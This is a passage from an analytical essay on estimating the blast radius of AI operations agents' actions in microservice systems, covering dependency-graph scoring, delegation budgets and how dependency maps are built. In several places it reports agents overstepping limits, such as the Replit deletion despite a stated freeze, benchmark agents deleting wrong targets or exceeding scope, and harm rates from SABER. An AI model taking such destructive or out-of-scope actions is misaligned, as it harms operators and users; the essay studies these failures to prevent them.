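The same mistake also produces false alarms. Going forward from the receipt service, the program finds checkout, the inventory service and the database, but restarting the receipt service can't hurt any of them. A decent simulation would give these a *p* near zero, so they would add little to the score. But if the program uses a rule of thumb, such as halving the chance with every hop, it will score restarting the receipt service at 0.41 and restarting the database at 0.30. An agent using these scores would be more careful about restarting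 the service that emails receipts than the database that holds the stock records.

Experiments support the backward direction. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) describes a test on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop. Slowing the network connection of one copy of the recommendation service also slowed both copies of the front end, which call that service. Khan and Farea (2026), in *eIRWR*, simulated faults on call graphs from Alibaba with thousands of services. In one example, service D fails, and service B, which sends 62% of its calls to D, ends up with the highest anomaly score of all 11,966 services, including D. A dependent service can therefore look worse than the service where the fault began, for instance because it keeps retrying and adds its own delays and errors to the ones it receives.

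The words "upstream" and "downstream" don't reliably indicate direction. The Online Boutique study calls the callers upstream, while Khan and Farea describe the services that suffer from a fault as downstream victims. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* refers to downstream services and to services "reachable" from the target, without stating which way its arrows point. Anyone who rebuilds the formula has to establish the direction first, and can check the result by confirming that a database known to be important gets a large blast radius.

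### Missing links and distant services

Suppose nobody has discovered that checkout calls the inventory service. Without checkout's 0.250, the restart's score falls from 0.795 to 0.545, so the estimate misses 31% of the risk. The program also misses the receipt service, which it can reach only through checkout, and this lowers the score further to 0.540. The further drop is small here, but in a large company a single missing link could hide dozens of services.

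A link missing from the dependency graph can only lower the score, so this error always makes an action look safer than it is. GuardedAct's simulation doesn't catch the error either, because the simulated copy has the same graph and a failure can't spread along a link the copy lacks. The GuardedAct paper acknowledges that the method assumes a complete graph and that fast-changing systems may not have one.

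The three-hop limit is also open to question. GuardedAct's designers chose it after a pilot study in which effects beyond three hops made up less than 2% of the observed degradation. But their test application ran in only 30 containers, and larger systems can have longer chains. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), describing Google's approach in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, define a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service that relies on it. They note that such a dependency can bring down the whole service wherever it sits in the chain. If the shop's engineers inserted two more programs between checkout and the database, checkout would be four hops away. A three-hop search would miss it, even though checkout would still fail whenever the database did.

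It would be safer to follow critical links to the end and apply the hop limit only to the others. This requires knowing which links are critical, which a list of calls doesn't show. Khan and Farea give the example of a service that calls a recommendation engine and returns a stored or default answer when the engine times out. The call appears on the map like any other, but the engine's failure doesn't spread through it. Treynor and colleagues also advise counting each dependency only once, however many paths lead to it. The GuardedAct formula already counts each service once because it adds over a set of services, not over paths.

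### Learning the spread from past actions

In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate the spread from records of earlier repairs instead of simulating each new one. They start with the graph's adjacency matrix, *A*, a table with one row and one column for every service. If rows stand for the services that rely on something and columns for what they rely on, the entry in the inventory service's row and the database's column is 1, and the entry in the database's row and the inventory service's column is 0. They then scale each row so that its entries add up to 1.

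Multiplying the table by itself gives *A*², which picks out chains of two links. In the shop, the entry for checkout and the database is 0 in *A* and 1 in *A*², because checkout reaches the database in two steps. The receipt service first appears in the database's column in *A*³. The blast radius of an action on target *t* is

*b* = (1/*n*) Σᵥ *σ*( Σₖ *αₖ* (*Aᵏ*)[*v*, *t*] )

where *n* is the number of services, *v* runs through all of them, and *k* runs from 0 to 3. Each *αₖ* is a learned number for how much influence survives after *k* steps, and *σ* is a learned S-shaped curve that turns the total influence on a service into a value between 0 and 1. The outer sum and the division by *n* take the average over all services. To fit these numbers, Dai and colleagues recorded whether each service's latency, error rate or resource use deviated within 60 seconds of each past action. Their data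 came from Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services, and comprised 8,320 recorded decisions.

With this average, nobody has to guess how quickly effects fade with distance. But it has no importance weights, so the receipt service counts as much as checkout. It also shrinks as the company grows. The chances of degradation in the restart column above average 0.6 over the shop's four services. Adding 36 services unrelated to the database lowers the average to 0.06, while the GuardedAct sum stays at 0.795. A threshold that works for a small company would therefore let almost any action through at a large one.

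Scaling the rows can also understate the influence of a necessary dependency. If checkout also called a payment service, its row would contain two entries of one half, and the database's influence on checkout would be halved, even though losing either the database or the payment service stops orders. The learned curve may correct for some of this, but it can't distinguish a service with two necessary dependencies from one with two interchangeable ones.

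The formula also takes only the target as an input, so it gives the same result for a restart and a settings rollback on the same database. The shop's agent most needs to see the difference in blast radius between those two actions. But Dai and colleagues report different values for two actions in the same incident, and they mention that each type of action has its own blast-radius profile, so the working system presumably uses more than the formula shows.

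### Keeping reach, reversibility and doubt apart

Dai and colleagues make a stronger case for how they use the blast radius. They combine it with two other numbers for every proposed action, the chance that a rollback would fail or take too long and the uncertainty about the outcome. A model estimates the rollback risk from past rollbacks. To estimate uncertainty, they train five separate models to predict the outcome and measure how much the predictions differ. Large differences suggest that the action or the situation is unlike anything in the records. Each of the three numbers has its own limit, and exceeding any one of them rules the action out.

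They illustrate the idea with two actions that each have a 70% chance of fixing the fault. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing a cache (a store of recent answers that spares the database repeated work) has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. They conclude that a single score isn't enough to distinguish the two actions. That is true of a score for success, but a single *risk* score would easily distinguish them, because the restart has a larger blast radius and is harder to reverse.

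Averaging an action's blast radius with the chance that the operator can't undo it gives a score that doesn't show which precaution to take. Sending all of a shop's traffic through a different data centre might have a blast radius of 0.7 and a 0.1 chance that the operator can't undo it. Deleting one supplier's price history might have a blast radius of 0.1 and a 0.7 chance that the operator can't undo it. Both average 0.4, but the traffic change needs a quiet hour and someone ready to reverse it, while the deletion needs a backup beforehand.

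In one of Dai and colleagues' test incidents, the payment service lost part of its network connection. The standard repair was a restart, which risked corrupting payments in progress and affecting six other services. The restart's values were 0.52 for blast radius, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The limit for irreversibility was 0.55, so the system rejected the restart and drained the connections instead, an action with values of 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31. The restart's blast radius was within its limit, so a rule based on reach alone would have allowed it. The blast radius value shouldn't be taken literally, because an average of 0.52 over 41 services would correspond to about 21 failures rather than the six at risk here.

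When Dai and colleagues combined the three values into one, harmful or failed repairs rose by 36%. But that version also passed less than half as many decisions to a person, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the values separate. GuardedAct combines blast radius and reversibility into a single "rollback confidence". This is simpler to operate, and an organisation that starts this way can still record the two values separately.

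The cache example also shows how much these numbers depend on the state of the system. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the whole system serve 3,000. If an agent clears that cache at full load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload can continue indefinitely. Clearing the cache is then among the most dangerous actions available, and both the 0.10 and the 0.98 would be badly wrong. They might be about right when the load is only 200 requests a second, which the database can handle without the cache.

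### A budget for a chain of agents

A limit on each action doesn't restrict how many actions an agent takes, or what happens when it passes work to other agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget for both. Every resource *r* receives a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, before any agent starts work. A session starts with a ceiling, and each action uses some of it up. An agent can touch a resource only if the resource is within its permitted scope and

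blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount already spent

When an agent delegates part of its task, the second agent receives a scope and a limit no larger than the first agent's, and the amount already used counts toward the second agent's limit. Software outside the model tracks the total.

Muruaga proves that under these rules the set of resources within an agent's reach can never grow as work passes down the chain. The second agent's scope is part of the first agent's, so it adds no resources. The second agent's ceiling is no higher than the first's, and the amount already used is no lower, so the remaining allowance is no larger. Any resource that fits within the second agent's remaining allowance therefore also fit within the first's. The same reasoning applies at every later handover. If an attacker or a bad instruction takes over an agent deep in the chain, the damage stays within what that agent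 could reach.

Say a coordinating agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and hands a task to a helper. By default the ceiling shrinks to 70% at each handover, so the helper gets 0.70. Muruaga's sample scores are 0.88 for a production database, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.14 for a calendar entry. The helper can't act on the database. It can edit one shared document, which leaves 0.30, and then change a calendar entry but not a second document.

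The theorem requires the scores to be the same for every agent in the chain, but they don't have to be right. Muruaga states that the values affect only how tight the bound is. If the shop's engineers scored the inventory database at 0.30, perhaps because they copied its outdated rating, the helper could restart it during the sale, and the theorem would still hold. It guarantees that delegation doesn't increase an agent's reach, but whether that reach was acceptable to begin with depends on the scores.

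Muruaga calculates each score as a weighted sum, with 40% for how many people and systems a resource affects, 40% for how hard a loss is to reverse and 20% for how sensitive the data is. The production database gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on these factors, for a score of 0.88. The factors are sensible, but someone has to judge the value of each. The score is also set per resource, not per action, so reading a table would use as much of the budget as dropping it, although a separate approval check scores individual actions.

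Two gaps matter for infrastructure work. The theorem covers a single chain, so if a coordinator starts three helpers side by side, it doesn't determine whether they share one allowance or get one each. The budget also covers only one session, so an agent that starts a new session for every alert would get a fresh budget each time, however much it had done in the previous hour. Google's older *error budgets*, which Treynor and colleagues describe, run over a longer period, often a month. A service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time may be down for about 53 minutes a year, and once it has used up its allowance for the period, its team stops making most changes. Error budgets count failures that users have experienced, so they need no forecasts, but they can restrict changes only after some harm has occurred. An operator could use both session budgets and error budgets.

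These proposals define blast radius differently. GuardedAct's is a weighted sum, Dai and colleagues' is an average, and Muruaga's is a set of resources. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) uses the term for the distance between two actions in a company's hierarchy of resources, and notes that it doesn't measure severity. By that definition, reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero. A vendor's claim that its product "limits blast radius" therefore means little without a definition of the term.

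### Traffic and business value

Request counts are easy to collect and update automatically, which is probably why GuardedAct uses them as weights. But many of a shop's busiest services are not its most valuable. A panel of product suggestions on every page may receive far more requests than checkout. If the panel's weight is 1.0, losing it for half of the simulated minute adds 0.50 to the score, twice what checkout adds, even though customers can buy without suggestions.

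The sale may not change the score either. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* specifies only that request rates are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If an operator scales them by the busiest service at that moment, a sale that triples traffic everywhere leaves all the weights unchanged, and the restart scores 0.795 both during the sale and on a quiet day. Scaling by each year's peak would avoid this.

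*Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (2018) describes a different way to rank work. WeChat assigns each user request a priority based on its business significance and its effect on users, and every further request it triggers inherits that priority. WeChat uses these priorities to decide which requests to drop when a service is overloaded, but the same method could supply weights for calculating blast radius. The inventory database would then inherit the importance of checkout, regardless of the rating its own team gave it years ago.

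Better weights would not change every decision. If checkout, the inventory service and the database all had a weight of 1.0, the restart would score 2.305 and the rollback 0.170, so the restart would still be about 14 times worse. Weights matter much more when an agent compares actions on different services, or when a gate compares a score with a fixed limit.

### Deleted data

GuardedAct's formula fits slowness and errors, which travel from a service to its callers within seconds, but it can miss lost data. If the agent deletes last year's orders from a database, every service may stay healthy, and queries may even run faster because the tables are smaller. The simulation then shows no degradation, and the formula gives a blast radius of zero. Dai and colleagues' labels can also miss this loss because they cover only 60 seconds of health measurements.

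*Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, explains that systems with several synchronized copies of their data pass a mistaken deletion on to all of them, usually before anyone can stop it. A replica that would protect the shop during a restart therefore wouldn't protect it from a mistaken deletion. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. By then, the company may have to merge old backups with everything that has changed since.

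To judge a deletion, an agent needs a different map from the dependency graph, one that shows which copies synchronize with the data, which reports and services use it later, and which backups the command can't affect. A separate score for irreversibility helps, provided that it can block a deletion on its own. If it is multiplied by the blast radius, a radius of zero makes the result zero, however irreversible the deletion is.

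### Small actions that combine

An agent rarely takes just one action, and a sequence of steps that each look plausible can still cause harm. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in project workspaces, found that the rate of such harm averaged 21.0% across models and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%. Harm that spread beyond the intended target was less common, averaging 8.9%. The benchmark covers coding tasks, not repairs to live services, but its results suggest that checking one command at a time will miss a good deal of harm.

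Small actions can combine badly partly because they draw on the same spare capacity. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, a system becomes overloaded when added load plus lost capacity reaches its spare capacity, the gap between its normal capacity and its normal load. Suppose the inventory database can handle 1,000 queries a second and the sale sends it 800. The agent turns on detailed logging, which adds as much load as 120 more queries a second. It then removes a replica for repair, which reduces capacity by 100. Either change fits within the spare 200, but together they use 220. If the agent scores both steps when it draws up its plan, each score comes out near zero, and so does the total. A new simulation before the second step, using telemetry from after the first, could catch the problem. Huang and colleagues found more than one trigger in about 45% of the public incidents they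 studied, so such combinations are not unusual.

Once an overload starts, its size may have little to do with its cause. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) models a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients that get no answer retry every four steps. The system recovers from a short surge, but after a long enough one, the retries alone keep the server overloaded, and the backlog keeps growing even when demand is back to 30. Retrying is reasonable for each client, and answering whatever arrives is reasonable for the server, but together they keep the failure going. A sum that treats each service's chance of degrading separately omits this feedback loop. Reversing the agent's two changes would not necessarily end the outage, so a reversibility score calculated for each change separately would also be too optimistic.

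## Observation of live systems: how dependency maps are made and supplied to agents

Every blast-radius formula in the previous section takes a dependency graph as an input. An engineer can draw that graph for a shop with four parts, but in a company with thousands of services, software has to assemble it from four kinds of evidence: records of individual requests, records of network connections, the code that defines the infrastructure, and the service records that people write by hand. Each kind lacks some links that another includes.

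### Following requests

When a customer clicks "buy", *distributed tracing* gives the request a unique identifier, which each service passes along with every call it makes. Each service also writes a *span*, a record of one piece of work that names the span that triggered it. Tracing software gathers the spans that share an identifier and arranges them into a tree. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) describes a simple way to merge many trees into one graph, by drawing an arrow from each parent span's service to the services of its child spans and then deleting duplicate arrows.

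Traces are the most informative source because they show real calls between named services, but they cover only services that run the tracing software. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) points out that old programs and third-party products often don't run it. Each one that doesn't leaves a gap in the dependency map.

Services that run the tracing software can still lose the identifier if a request passes its work, inside the service, to a custom queue or callback that the software doesn't recognize. The work still gets done, so no test fails, but the next call starts a new trace with no parent. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 TikTok services (59.4%) in a July 2025 snapshot.

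Software that builds a dependency map can't simply attach every call that has no parent to a nearby request, because that would invent links. When Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 such calls, 53.3% were work that no user request had caused or that engineers had detached on purpose, and only 15.6% were requests that had lost their identifier. Backstitch, an AI agent, replays requests to find which calls belong to them and then repairs the code. Over 112 days, it helped cut the share of broken calls from 20.12% to 8.55%.

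Recording every request is expensive, so companies record a sample. One of Meta's sampling rules, for its advertising system, records 0.01% of requests. At that rate, code that runs once a day would take an average of 27 years to appear in a trace.

Message queues can also make an arrow in a dependency map point the wrong way. The demonstration application in *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* has three links through Kafka, a widely used queue: from checkout to Kafka, from Kafka to accounting, and from Kafka to fraud detection. Checkout relies on Kafka to accept its messages, so the first arrow matches the dependency. Accounting relies on Kafka for its input, but that arrow points from Kafka to accounting because it follows the message. A program that reads every arrow as "relies on" will conclude that a failure in accounting endangers checkout, and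 it will fail to identify accounting as affected when Kafka fails. In the shop, the receipt service picks up completed orders in much the same way, so a map built from traces may show that link backward.

### Watching the network

Monitoring software can also record which programs open network connections to each other, without changing the programs. In *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, Trivedi and Pranava (2026) did this for 20 test services with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. All 20 services looked like the same Python program, so the software identified each one by the port where it accepted connections. Three minutes of traffic produced 13,615 events and 32 links.

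Trivedi and Pranava built the test system themselves and sent steady traffic to every service. They say they have no evidence about paths that run rarely or only under specific conditions. Monitoring also slowed responses on a small machine near its limit, where median response time rose from 112 to 542 milliseconds and p99 latency from 688 to 7,910 milliseconds. They recommend capturing traffic off-peak, which is reasonable but will miss any link that services use only at the peak, such as a second payment provider that checkout calls when the first is overloaded.

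The software records a connection only when it opens. If the inventory service opens its database connections at startup and keeps them open for weeks, a three-minute capture would miss one of the shop's most important links.

Network addresses also don't always show where a connection came from. *Network address translation* rewrites the addresses on traffic as it moves between networks, and two containers on different machines can both have the address 172.17.0.2. Landau and colleagues built Ripple, a tool that adds an identifier to one packet of each connection so that a copy of Ripple on the receiving machine can identify the source. In most of their nine test scenarios, it found every link and no false ones. The applications tested had only 16 to 34 links, however. Ripple also has to run on both machines, and a company can't install it on its payment provider's servers.

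### Reading definitions and records

Many companies define their servers, databases and network rules in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates the real resources from them. Terraform also keeps a *state* file that records which real resource corresponds to each definition. These files include resources that have not yet received a request, such as a standby database, which traces and network records would not show.

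They are less helpful about calls between services. The files for the inventory service may set up its machine and its permission to reach the database without mentioning checkout. Such files can also be wrong about what exists, because an engineer can change a firewall rule by hand. When Grigorev's website was deleted, the automation went wrong because it misidentified which resources were real.

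Service records are the usual place to find an owner or a criticality rating. They can also include dependencies that instruments are likely to miss, such as a finance report that reads the stock table once a month, but somebody has to keep them up to date. *Monitoring CMDB data quality using dashboard metrics in CMDB success advisor* (2026) describes a dashboard that ServiceNow offers for finding incomplete, stale and duplicate records in its widely used configuration management database (CMDB). The dashboard's existence suggests that these faults are common, but doesn't show how common.

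Good measurements of CMDB accuracy are scarce. BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost* reports a YouGov survey in which 56% of companies rated their CMDB 85% accurate or less. Oomnitza, which sells software for managing such data, commissioned the survey, and the companies were estimating their own accuracy. Even 85% accuracy would be a poor basis for calculating a blast radius. If each of the three links in the shop's chain had an independent 85% chance of being recorded, all three would be recorded only 61% of the time.

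Government auditors have checked simpler inventories, which list systems without the links between them. The US Justice Department's inspector general found incomplete and outdated entries in the department's list of information systems, although most of the deficiencies were minor. A 2017 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found 22 errors in the entries for 19 systems. Links are probably harder to keep current than these entries, because a change to the system at either end can make a link wrong.

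The table compares the four sources on the links that most often go missing.

| Source | Rarely used paths | Message queues | Shared databases | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request traces | Only if the sample includes such a request | Often broken or backward | Shows which services call the database, if they run tracing software | Shows the call, but nothing behind it |
| Network connections | Only if a connection opens during the capture | Shows who connects to the queue, but not who reads whose messages | Shows who connects, but not which tables they use | Shows an address, which may not identify the supplier |
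| Infrastructure code and state | Included if someone defined them | Usually shows the queue, and sometimes who may use it | Usually shows the database and who may reach it | Seldom shows more than a setting or a password |
| Service records | Included if someone wrote them down | Same | Same | Same, often with a contact |

The obvious response is to combine these sources. In *The Dependency Black Hole*, Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta (2026) combined build data, work tickets and ownership records to map a product with 267 services. They first had to remove records with missing service identifiers, unclear owners or duplicate links. This cleaning is necessary, but a record without an identifier may be the only evidence of a real link. Every two weeks, they showed the graphs to the company's teams and asked whether any major services or relations were missing. This seems a good way to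 find dependencies missing from the collected data, though few companies will do it routinely.

### The size and turnover of real maps

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) studies the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. On December 21, 2022, Meta had 18,500 active services running as more than 12 million copies. The paper reports 393,622 links between services but gives the figure as "over 180,000" in its summary of findings, and it doesn't explain the difference.

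Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a service. On an average day, 60% of the service names in Meta's records came from a single platform, which gives each customer's machine-learning model its own name. Another platform, which schedules training jobs, ran as more than 270,000 copies under one name. Leaving out both platforms reduces the count from 18,500 services to 7,400. The service with the most callers, a store of passwords and keys, had 14,084, but 78% of them belonged to the two platforms. A formula that counts affected services would therefore produce very different blast radii for the same outage, depending on how a platform team named its services.

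Many service names are also short-lived. Over 22 months, Meta's teams deployed 180,000 new ones and retired 89.7% of them. Most of this turnover came from the machine-learning platform. Among ordinary services, 40% lasted the whole 22 months, and 7.7% disappeared within a week.

The other large body of published data comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* (Luo, Xu and Lu, 2021) found that Alibaba's request trees vary enormously in size and that many services are hot spots. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a later dataset covering 14 days of 2022, with 64,751 services and 543,948 links. Among the roughly 28,000 services with trackable lifetimes, 64 appeared and 157 disappeared, or about 16 changes a day. At that rate, a week-old map would wrongly include or omit about 110 services, not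 counting any changes in which services call each other.

Traffic is very uneven. The busiest 1% of Alibaba's services received 87% of all calls, while 21% of services received fewer than ten recorded calls in two weeks. A service with nine recorded calls appears in at most nine of the 6,720 three-minute periods in those two weeks, so a single three-minute capture would have at most about one chance in 750 of including it. Rare requests may also use quite different parts of the system. For services with one clearly dominant call pattern, 15% of the other patterns shared no calls with it.

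Watching for longer finds more links, but the map then includes services that call only occasionally. One Alibaba service ranked 26th by the number of services that called it at any time in the 14 days, but 4,809th by the number that called it in an average minute. The 14-day map suggests that a one-minute restart of this service would harm far more services than it probably would. For a deletion, the 14-day map is the better guide because every occasional caller will eventually request the data, so an agent would ideally have both the 14-day and per-minute maps.

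Two maps of the same system can differ even when the software has not changed. In *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, repeated runs of one 16-service application produced between 22 and 30 links, with a median of 23. A map with the median number of links would lack at least seven that another run found.

*Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) measured how many of Alibaba's traces are incomplete. Alibaba numbers each call by its position in the tree, so that call 0.2 leads to 0.2.1, which leads to 0.2.1.1. If the data includes 0.2 and 0.2.1.1 but not 0.2.1, a call is missing. Such gaps appear in 35.23% of traces in the 2021 data and 11.42% in the 2022 data. The true shares of incomplete traces could be higher, because calls missing from the end of a branch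 leave no gap in the numbers.

A dependency map can be complete even when individual traces are not, because a busy link that goes missing at random will still appear in thousands of other traces. Systematic losses are more serious, such as when a queue drops the identifier every time. Traces can also miss deeper calls. In one set of Meta's traces, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended there early, at a service whose further calls went unrecorded, though most traces in the set were shallower. Someone investigating a blast radius needs the distant links most, because they are the hardest to guess.

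Services that share a machine can affect each other without any call between them. Alibaba's machines each hosted 15 running copies of services on average, and a service that uses up a machine's processor can slow the others on it. Winchester and colleagues note that tools based only on traces can't capture this kind of dependency.

There is much less public data on how fast the links themselves change. The fullest history of a service graph that Bakhtin (2025) could obtain for *Temporal Network Analysis of Microservice Architectural Degradation* covered 42 services at seven points in time. To decide how often to rebuild its map, a company will probably have to measure how fast its own links change.

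### How one link reaches the model

*Blast Radius Is a Graph Query* (Kaplankiran, 2026) describes how a fact, such as that checkout relies on the inventory service, reaches an agent at Edge Delta, a company that sells monitoring software and agents.

Recording that one service calls another is easier than matching the different names each service goes by. For example, a trace shows checkout calling "inventory-service", but the cluster that runs the shop's programs lists the same service as "inv-api", and its code is in a repository named "stock". The software has to match these names to one service before it stores the link. Edge Delta keeps one entry for each service and lists the other names as aliases, so a search for any of the three finds the same entry.

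The software then records when each link became true and when it stopped being true. Retired links remain in storage, but queries ignore them. The software also counts how many times it has rediscovered each fact. To find what would suffer if the inventory service failed, it follows dependency links backward, as the previous section recommends, and ignores links that record ownership or documentation. Kaplankiran warns that including those links would put nearly every service in the company within two hops of the incident.

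The answer then has to fit into the prompt alongside the logs and code already there. Edge Delta sends a ranked list of limited length and marks it if there are more results. The agent's rules forbid it from concluding from a marked list that something doesn't exist. This is useful because an agent could otherwise treat the first page of dependents as the whole blast radius.

Ranking and expiry both involve compromises. Edge Delta ranks search results by how often its software has confirmed them, which pushes down names that appeared once by mistake but could also push down the monthly finance report. If the software retires any link that has been quiet for a week, it will drop the finance report for about three weeks of every month, and an agent that restarts the database on the night of the report won't see that dependency. If it waits three months, it will keep warning about services that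 no longer exist. It would be safer to vary the expiry period with how often each link normally appears, and to show the model when each link was last observed.

If a dependency map lists one service under two names, a search for the blast radius can miss the services that depend on it. Suppose the traces link checkout to "inventory-service" and the network records link "inv-api" to the database, but both names refer to the same service. If the software treats them as different services, a search backward from the database stops at "inv-api" and misses checkout, even though both links are in the map and correct. This is more serious than Kaplankiran suggests when he writes that a leftover duplicate only means that an engineer has to do a second lookup, which is true if the engineer is searching by name.

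Kaplankiran considers a wrong merge worse, because it combines two services' dependencies and corrupts every calculation that passes through them. The shop, for example, has two databases named "inventory-db", one in production and one in staging. If the software merged them, an agent might see the production database labelled as a safe place to rehearse changes. The matching step should therefore keep entries from different environments separate, even when they otherwise look the same.

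Finally, a correct fact can become outdated between the prompt and the action. *The Agent That Scheduled Itself Into the Maintenance Window*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the example of a freeze that starts at 5 p.m. on a Friday. An agent that reads the calendar at 4:50 and acts at 5:05 breaks the freeze, even though it correctly followed the information it had. The post recommends tools that return current freezes, open incidents and approvals, and requiring the agent to consult them just before any destructive step. The delay from each check is small compared with the harm from an outage.

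### What shipped products supply

The AWS and Azure operations agents described earlier supply technical facts, including AWS's resource map and Microsoft's downtime estimates. The customer presumably has to supply business facts, such as when a sale closes. Before trusting a map like AWS's, a customer would want to know what share of the real links it contains. The customer could check this by running the agent on a system whose links its engineers already know well.

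AWS's general advice on running agents leaves much of the work to the customer. Its *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* sorts organisations into five levels of maturity. At the lowest, operational knowledge "lives with individuals", and at the fourth, named owners keep each entry current. It also warns of emergency runbooks that refer to retired systems or people who have moved on. The levels are a reasonable checklist, but the guidance doesn't report whether agents cause fewer outages at organisations with higher levels of maturity.

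Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools, offers a more specific product. Its documentation, *IaCM Blast Radius Agent*, describes a step that runs after Terraform (or OpenTofu, a similar tool) has planned changes and before anyone applies them. The step combines an analysis of the dependencies between resources with a language model's judgment, and gives the whole plan a risk score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 is medium and 7 to 10 is high. The score reflects the combined risk of all the changes, so it can differ from that of the riskiest single resource. Engineers can view each resource's dependencies up to three hops away in either direction, and can set the pipeline to require approval above a chosen score.

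The step examines the change before it happens and produces a number that other software can act on, but it covers only changes that go through Terraform or OpenTofu. If the shop's agent restarts the database with a direct command, there is no plan to score. Even when someone changes the database through Terraform, the step may miss the effect on checkout unless the definitions connect the two. Customers can also replace the built-in language model with their own, so a 6 from one model may not mean the same as a 6 from another.

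The documentation includes no data on how many plans that scored 9 went on to cause an outage, how many harmful plans scored 2, or whether the same plan gets the same score twice. Without such data, the cutoff between medium and high is only a convention, and a team that wants a meaningful approval threshold will have to compare the scores with its own record of failed changes.

Kaplankiran says Edge Delta's agents often skipped the map and guessed when consulting it was optional, and that requiring the lookup in every investigation improved their diagnoses more than any model upgrade had. Kaplankiran gives no numbers and doesn't explain how the company measured the quality of diagnoses. The result also concerns only diagnosis, and an agent that correctly diagnoses a slow database can still restart it during a sale.

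### The practitioners' case for context

Many practitioners argue that missing context is the main limit on these agents. The CNCF post about senior engineers in Bengaluru says, "AI’s biggest challenge in operations isn’t model capability. It’s context." On this view, a company should build a current map that joins its code, infrastructure, live signals and operational knowledge before adding agents. The post also recommends keeping old versions of the map, so that investigators can see what information an agent had when it acted. That advice is good whether or not the larger claim is right, because old versions would have shown what information the agent had in the Kiro case, which is still an open question.

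The evidence for the larger claim is thin. The post reports one broad question put to the room, about where AI in reliability engineering stands. It doesn't say how many people were there or how many disagreed, only that the room "largely shared" its conclusion. Its author came with a theory about context and returned to it throughout the day, which probably influenced both the conversations and the choice of what to report. Some of the stories also fit other explanations. An agent that "confidently" fixes the wrong thing may lack a fact, or it may have the fact and reason badly.

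The post's most detailed story describes a call about an outage one night several years ago. Eight vendors joined, each with a dashboard showing that its own part was healthy. The cause was in a subcontractor's network data, which nobody had connected to any monitoring system. The story is believable and shows how much harm a missing data source can do. But it involves no AI agent, so it can't show whether context or model capability limits agents more.

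The tianpan.co post similarly argues that a more capable model would just plan "more efficiently into the maintenance window". Its main example, the Replit deletion, fits this argument poorly because the user had told the agent about the freeze.

Practitioners are reliable on narrower questions. The engineers who reviewed the graphs of Zabardast and colleagues were well placed to notice a missing service because they worked on the system. Judging whether context is the *main* obstacle requires comparing two causes, and an engineer who has watched an agent fail usually hasn't seen it attempt the same task with the missing fact supplied. Edge Delta's before-and-after account comes closer to such a comparison, but it doesn't quite support the practitioners' view, because the agents already had access to the map and often didn't check it.

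## Experiments on telling the agent about target and stakes

A controlled experiment can make this comparison properly by changing only the information the agent receives. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this for infrastructure work. It varied how clearly a request named its target and whether the request indicated that a mistake could do wide damage. Agents did far better when the request named the target, but they acted almost as often with an indication of wide damage as without one.

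### One job, 32 wordings

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, contains 69 task families, each a small routine job modelled on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The jobs include closing stale bug reports, deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each job has 32 versions of the request, which makes 2,208 in all. The versions differ in three ways. The user's intent has four levels of clarity, from a fully stated action to a hint. The target also has four, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. The blast radius has two levels, a contained setting and a shared or production setting where a mistake would affect other people and be impossible to undo.

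One of the jobs is to delete a pod that keeps crashing. A pod is a running copy of a program in Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. In an invented example, the most explicit request might be "Delete the pod orders-worker-3 in our test cluster; it keeps crashing." A version with a vague target might be "Delete the bad worker pod", when several pods fit that description. A version with vague intent might be "orders-worker-3 is acting up again", which leaves unclear whether the user wants the pod deleted or diagnosed. A version with a larger blast radius would mention a production cluster that several teams share.

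Everything else stays the same. Before each run, a script restores the same starting state inside an isolated container, and the agent works without stopping for permission. Software then compares the system's state before and after the run. If the agent deleted orders-worker-3 and nothing else, the run is a safe success. If it deleted a healthy neighbouring pod instead, it hit the wrong target. If it deleted every worker pod to get rid of one, it exceeded its scope, even though the crashing pod is gone. Ji and colleagues score the actual changes, so they don't have to trust the agent's account of its work or another model's opinion of it.

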